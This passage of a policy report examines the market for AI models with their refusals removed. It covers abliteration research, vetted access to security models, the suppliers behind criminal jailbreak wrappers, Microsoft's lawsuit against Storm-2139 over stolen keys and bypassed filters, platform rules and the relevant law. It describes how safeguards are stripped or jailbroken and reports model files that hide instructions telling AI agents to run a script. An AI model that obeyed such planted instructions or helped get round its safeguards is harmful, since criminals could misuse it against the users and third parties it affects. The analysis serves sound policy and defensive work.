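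Only the harm an upload adds counts against it, and advocates can reasonably argue that one more upload adds very little when a nearly identical model is already online. But every uploader can argue this, so it may be a defense of each copy without showing that the whole supply is harmless. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that this is still different from distributing finished models to everyone.

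The evidence of harm to third parties is thin but worrying. According to the non-profit Counter Extremism Project, someone in a chat room for supporters of the Islamic State group claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. Nobody has shown that the claim was true or that the AI's answers were useful.

Andrew Arditi, whose research made refusals easier to remove, has not settled on either side. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues argued that their method made removal slightly easier but did not substantially change the risk of publishing weights. They also warned that misuse could become a significant danger as models improved. By November 2026 anyone could download a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals, and Arditi told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." His earlier argument that one method added little risk is easier to accept when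 the models themselves can't do much damage.

### Vetted access

Vetted access means that a provider relaxes its filters only for customers it has checked. In 2026 Anthropic ran two such schemes for security work. Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software, and the Cyber Verification Program gave vetted professionals models with fewer blocks. On October 6 Anthropic merged them into one programme with three tiers, all of which include Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and later models.

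*Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary for Korean programmers, describes the program's three tiers. Defense Access covers monitoring networks, responding to break-ins and analysing malware, and individual researchers can apply. Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests but is open only to organisations. Specialized Access is the highest tier. Higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter identity and security checks.

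Members have to let Anthropic keep their data. Those with Defense Access must also adopt a login method that resists phishing and stop using API keys by December 15, 2026. A key stolen from a member would give a criminal a model with weaker filters, so it would be worth far more than the $4 key Trim said he had bought.

Organisations other than private security firms can also get access. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a separate verification programme for the life sciences and reports that Mythos 5.2 costs the same per token as the public Fable 5.2. Verified US government security teams can use Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). OpenAI has made narrower arrangements, such as letting SecureBio test an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with the filters off. SecureBio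 needed that access to evaluate the safeguards, whereas Anthropic's customers use Mythos 5.2 for everyday work.

Checking customers avoids much of the problem of public release, because the provider knows who they are, keeps their records and can cut them off. An approved employee could still misuse the model, though, and a thief could take over an approved account.

The scheme also leaves out many lawful users. A freelance tester hired by a bank to break into its network can get help with malware analysis but can't apply alone for the tier that covers the test. Neither verification programme covers moderation teams or novelists unless their work involves security or biology. Anyone who can't let a provider keep their data is excluded as well.

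Foreign defenders have had particular difficulty getting access, because until the October change only some vetted American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, told Scientific American that keeping the best tools from allies would make the United States less safe, because the failure of a major European bank would hurt Americans too.

A provider or government can also withdraw access suddenly. After the US order of June 2026 took Mythos 5 offline, selected organisations got it back only when the government gave permission (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). Woodward feared that the order would drive customers from American companies to Chinese ones. A tester who had already downloaded an open-weight model would have kept access to it.

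Weidmann's warning about the powerful fits these arrangements fairly well, since governments and large companies can qualify most easily. Anthropic has tried to help some of the others without giving them the model. Its free OSS Scanner, which Anthropic (2026) announced in October, uses the company's strongest models to check open-source software for flaws, so a volunteer who maintains a small project can get the results without applying for Mythos. A service like that can't help a novelist, because she needs the text the model refuses to write. A provider could check her age and relax its refusals about sex and violence in fiction, while keeping its filters for hacking and biology.

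## What can courts, platforms and suppliers do about the trade?

Most sellers of unrestricted models depend on ordinary companies for a website, a way to take payments and often the model itself. Any of these companies can drop a seller, but most see only a small part of what he does, and he can usually replace a company that drops him.

| Who can act | What they can see | What they can do | How the trade gets round it |
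|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests, answers and the account that pays | Block requests, close the account, sue | Another account or another model |
| Routing service | The requests it passes on and the account that pays | Cut off access to every model it offers | Buying from model providers directly |
| Web host or domain registrar | The public site, its traffic and the customer's details | Take the site offline | A new host or address |
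| Payment processor | Amounts, dates and the merchant's account | Refuse the merchant or demand changes | Another processor, or direct cryptocurrency payments |
| Model repository | Files, descriptions and download counts | Delete files, suspend uploaders | Another repository |
| Marketplace | Advertisements and buyers' complaints | Remove the advertisement, ban the seller | Another forum or a Telegram channel |
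| Seller | Usually everything customers send and receive | Refuse requests or customers | Customers go to another seller |

### What Kriminal's suppliers can see

ThreatDown argues that a wrapper like Kriminal is hard to shut down because each of its suppliers knows only part of what it does. Cloudflare carries the site's traffic but doesn't know what the site is for. NowPayments runs the cryptocurrency checkout and sees a payment, but not what the customer bought. Anyone who wants Kriminal taken offline would therefore have to file about a dozen abuse reports, each covering part of the business.

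The argument is stronger for Cloudflare and NowPayments than for xAI, which could search its own records for the instructions that Kriminal apparently attaches to every request. xAI also has clear grounds to close the account. SiliconANGLE points out that Grok's usage policy bans both jailbreaking and reselling the model's answers.

A single successful report can interrupt the service, since Kriminal can't sell much without a model, a website or a checkout. Suppose it has four essential suppliers, and each has a 30% chance of closing its account in a given month. If they decide independently, there is a 76% chance that at least one will close the account, and an average of 1.2 closures a month. Operators who can replace a supplier in a day would lose, on average, little more than a day's business each month. If each replacement took ten days, they could lose up to 12 days. How quickly a seller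 can replace a supplier therefore matters more than how many reports it takes to close an account.

Model providers have the most useful information, and much of the criminal market depends on them. Ciancaglini and Sancho found that the market had consolidated around lasting services that jailbreak commercial models. A routing service like OpenRouter could also block a wrapper's instructions across all the models it offers, but only for requests that pass through it.

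### Hosts, payments and marketplaces

A web host or domain registrar knows less, but a court can order it to act. In May 2026 a federal court in New York took away the domain name of sellers of fraudulent certificates, which make malicious software look as if a trusted company had approved it. The legal blog internetcases reports that Microsoft had already revoked more than 200 certificates without stopping the sellers, who used shell companies and forged identity documents to pass checks. The court treated the failure of those revocations as a reason to take the domain name.

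Payment processors can put strong pressure on businesses that want to accept bank cards. In 2025 they pressed Civitai, a website for sharing image models, into banning models of real people, which some users had used to make nonconsensual pornography. Civitai gave uploaders a short warning before deleting the files, which helped the models survive. Its users organised an archive and moved thousands of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Payment processors have less power over sellers like Xanthorox's developer, who takes only cryptocurrency.

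Marketplaces had more influence when sellers relied on a single one. WormGPT was at first available only on HackForums, as Krebs on Security reported, so a ban there would have cut its creator off from his customers. Rapid7 describes GhostGPT, a later product, as typical of those sold through Telegram. A seller who loses a Telegram channel can open a new one, though he loses some of his reputation and may lose touch with old customers. Criminal forums also have little reason to ban a seller who delivers what he promised, because sellers bring them money or attention.

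### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The best-documented legal action against this kind of business concerns images, not text. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that outsiders were using its customers' API keys to make images that its rules prohibit. The keys gave access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service.

Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides its members into creators, who wrote the software; providers, who adapted it and sold access; and users, who made sexual images of celebrities without their consent, among other things. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes two pieces of software. One gave people who couldn't program a simple screen for requesting images, and the other passed their requests to Microsoft with a stolen key. The group therefore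 both resold access and supplied ways round the filters.

Microsoft cancelled and replaced the stolen keys, and says the group would otherwise have kept using them after September 2024. Microsoft expected the group to start again once it had new keys, so in December the company sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. A judge authorised Microsoft to seize a website that the company considered essential to the operation, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

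The seizure also produced evidence. When the court papers became public in January 2025, members of the group began to blame one another. Some published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, while others emailed the lawyers to inform on fellow members. One informant described a relay with more than 3,500 users, but nobody has verified that figure.

On February 27, 2025, Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified someone in Illinois but dropped its claims against that person, at least for now, in case criminal proceedings followed. The allegations below come from Microsoft's complaint, and no court has tested them.

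| Claim | What the defendants allegedly did |
|---|---|
| Computer misuse | Entered Microsoft's computers with other customers' keys |
| Copyright: evading access controls | Got past the key system and the content filters |
| Copyright: supplying tools | Offered software designed mainly for that purpose |
| Trademark | Made images whose hidden data named Microsoft as the source |
| Racketeering | Ran a continuing enterprise based on fraud |
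| Trespass | Used Microsoft's computers without permission |
| Interference with contracts | Used up the balances in other customers' accounts |

An American court can order a defendant in Iran to pay damages but has little means of collecting them. It has much more power over the internet's infrastructure. According to the complaint, the companies that manage all addresses ending in ".org" and ".net" are based in Virginia, and the group used both. A seller can avoid the risk of an American court order against its address by choosing one managed in another country.

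### How far the claims would reach

Microsoft's case was relatively strong because the keys were stolen. It even sued three users, apparently living in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, who do not seem to have made any prohibited images. Their alleged unauthorized access was enough for the computer-misuse claim.

A seller who opens his own account and pays his bills is harder to accuse of unauthorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to obtain information don't break the federal computer-misuse law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. It is therefore doubtful that jailbreaking a model through a genuine account of one's own counts as computer misuse. False documents or a stolen card would make other charges possible.

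Breach of contract is a simpler claim against such a seller. Microsoft's customer agreement forbids customers from working around technical limits, renting out its products or using them to host services for others. The members of Storm-2139 had got in through other customers' accounts, so Microsoft could not easily rely on that agreement and instead accused them of interfering with those customers' contracts. A provider that wins a contract claim can get damages or an order to stop, but it has to find the seller first. Breaking a contract is also not normally a crime.

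Microsoft's copyright claims could reach further. US law forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately forbids supplying tools designed mainly for that purpose. Microsoft argues that its filters are themselves creative works and also help protect its other software. If a court agreed, selling a jailbreak that gets past a provider's filters might be illegal even when the seller pays for his own account. As an alternative to proving its losses, Microsoft also asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million for each of the two copyright claims.

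But Congress wrote these rules mainly to stop digital piracy, and a judge might not accept that someone who makes a forbidden picture has accessed a copyrighted work. The same theory could threaten researchers who test filters without the provider's permission.

None of the seven claims fits a seller who runs a downloaded model on his own computers, because he doesn't use a provider's key, filter or server. The model's original developer could sue if the seller broke its licence, but many open-weight licences allow people to change and sell the model.

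### Has anyone gone to prison?

Microsoft (2025) says it sent evidence about Storm-2139 to the US Department of Justice, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol in March 2025. More than a year later, no arrest or judgment seems to have followed. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, which lists the company's operations up to June 2026, mentions only the seized domains in this case.

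The same list reports arrests and prison sentences in other cases, so Microsoft had good reason to mention any here. Nigerian police arrested people linked to RaccoonO365, a phishing-kit service, in December 2025, three months after Microsoft announced that it had seized 338 domains. RaccoonO365 had added an AI product, but its main business was stealing passwords. In February 2026, an Egyptian court sentenced members of another phishing-kit group to two to three years in prison and fines of about $30,000, 15 months after Microsoft seized the group's domains.

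These are the closest parallels to a prosecution in this trade. Prosecutors appear not to have publicly charged anyone in 2025 or 2026 for selling an unrestricted text model. They may be investigating in secret, but phishing kits are also easier to prosecute. A kit that copies Microsoft's login page has an obvious criminal purpose and leaves thousands of identifiable victims, whereas no identified victim has been publicly linked to WormGPT or Kriminal.

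Seizing infrastructure can have an effect without arrests. Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale to other criminals. Microsoft says that seizing the group's infrastructure under a court order and improving detection reduced fraudulent registrations by around 60%. The figure doesn't show how long the reduction lasted or how much of it came from the seizure. It is still encouraging for AI providers, because people who resell access to their models also need a steady supply of accounts.

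Other sellers come back after a seizure, so a seizure works best when the company that won it keeps looking for replacements. Microsoft and its partners seized about 2,300 domains in May 2025 to disrupt Lumma Stealer, malware that steals login details, and Microsoft still runs an automated programme to stop the operation from rebuilding.

### Hugging Face's rule on attack models

Hugging Face prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. It can delete files and suspend accounts. But the rule doesn't mention uncensored models, and removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that somebody designed it for attacks.

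The version of GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face removed in early October 2026 was labelled in its name as a model for offensive cyber work. Stokel-Walker found several similar models still online in November. One was a modified GLM-5.3 from a different uploader, described on its page as built for offensive cybersecurity. Its makers said they had tested it by having it write working ransomware and software that records what people type. Others included a DeepSeek model whose name referred to both cybersecurity and its lack of refusals. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the rest.

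Perhaps nobody had reported the others. In 2025, for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Transformer asked Hugging Face about models of real people. A spokeswoman said that staff were always working to identify forbidden content, and asked readers to report it. She did not say whether the company searched for such models itself.

Even consistent enforcement would have limits, because a rule about design depends heavily on how the uploader describes the model. The uploader of the removed GLM-5.3 also offers a version with a plainer name, which could have very similar abilities but is much easier to defend as a general-purpose model. Strict enforcement would make openly criminal advertising less common and attack models harder to find, but uploaders who word their descriptions carefully could keep publishing.

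A rule based on what a model can do would be harder to evade but would cover far more models. Unmodified GLM-5.3 can already write exploits, so a ban based on that ability would apply to Z.ai's own release. Hugging Face does have one rule based on possible uses. Its April 2025 policy requires uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that their content could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Uploaders who remove all of a model's refusals would find it hard to comply with a literal reading of this clause, though it may apply only to Australian users.

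GitHub, where programmers publish many of the applications built on these models, is more permissive. It forbids content that directly supports an unlawful attack or malware campaign already causing technical harm, unless the content also had a legitimate use before the abuse began. That rule would almost certainly allow a general chatbot with an unrestricted model.

Platforms find it easier to act when a file endangers the person who downloads it. In November 2026 the security company Malspark found five repositories on Hugging Face with malicious model files, several of them labelled "uncensored". Two contained a Windows trojan, a harmful program disguised as something useful, and three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, but Ollama's catalogue still offered an exact copy of one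 file, which had 173 downloads there (KIberblick, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, 2026). If the two platforms had shared the digital fingerprints of malicious files, they could have caught that copy automatically. But the same method would miss compressed copies of an unrestricted model.

### Laws on uses, tools and modified models

Fraud, extortion and breaking into computers are crimes whichever language model the criminal used, if any, and laws against them leave lawful users alone. However, these laws apply first to the customer, whom the police have to find, and usually only after someone has been harmed. A seller who knowingly helped may also be guilty, but a general suspicion that some customers are criminals is rarely enough.

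Laws against supplying hacking tools allow authorities to act before a tool is used in a crime. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a tool intending it to be used for hacking, or believing that it is likely to be. Security testers need many of the same tools as criminals, so such laws have to consider purpose, and a seller's advertising can be evidence against him. WormGPT's creator introduced it as a way to do "all sorts of illegal stuff". Xanthorox's terms forbid illegal use, which its developer could cite in his defence, though a court could decide that he didn't mean it.

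The European Union went further and banned nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Legislators could define these apps by their purpose because an app for undressing people without their consent has hardly any lawful use. A text model without refusals has many lawful uses, and the ban doesn't cover one that writes phishing emails or malware.

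A third approach is to place duties on whoever modifies a model. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, among other things, and providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. But under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals takes far less. It costs an estimated $1,200 or so for GLM-5.3, which would exceed the threshold only if the original training had cost less than $3,600.

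The threshold makes sense for a company that adapts a model to answer questions about its products, because full duties would be out of proportion. It is a poor measure of danger, since a change that takes very little computing can remove most of a model's safeguards. A rule could instead apply to anyone who deliberately removes safeguards, however little computing they use. Such a rule would be easy to enforce against a company like Abliteration.ai but very hard against an anonymous uploader.

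### Where is selling an unrestricted model lawful?

Selling a text model that doesn't refuse requests is generally lawful in the United States. No federal law forbids it merely because the refusals are missing, and Abliteration.ai sells one from California under its own name. Such sales are also generally lawful in the European Union and Britain, as long as the seller respects the model's licence and doesn't supply the model for crime. China is stricter because it has registration and security rules for AI services.

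The legal position depends more on how the seller obtained the model and what he says it is for than on how often it refuses:

| What the seller does | Likely position in the US, the EU and Britain |
|---|---|
| Sells a downloaded model with its refusals removed, for general use | Lawful if the licence allows it |
| Jailbreaks a hosted model through his own paid account | Breaks the provider's terms; whether it breaks computer-misuse or copyright law is unsettled |
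| Resells ordinary access through his own account | Usually breaks the provider's terms |
| Uses stolen keys, accounts or payment cards | Illegal |
| Knowingly supplies any of these to help with a crime | Usually illegal |
| Takes payment for a service that doesn't exist | Fraud |

Fraud by sellers who take payment and deliver nothing is probably among the easiest offences to prove, because those two facts are enough to show what happened. However, few cheated buyers are likely to report it.
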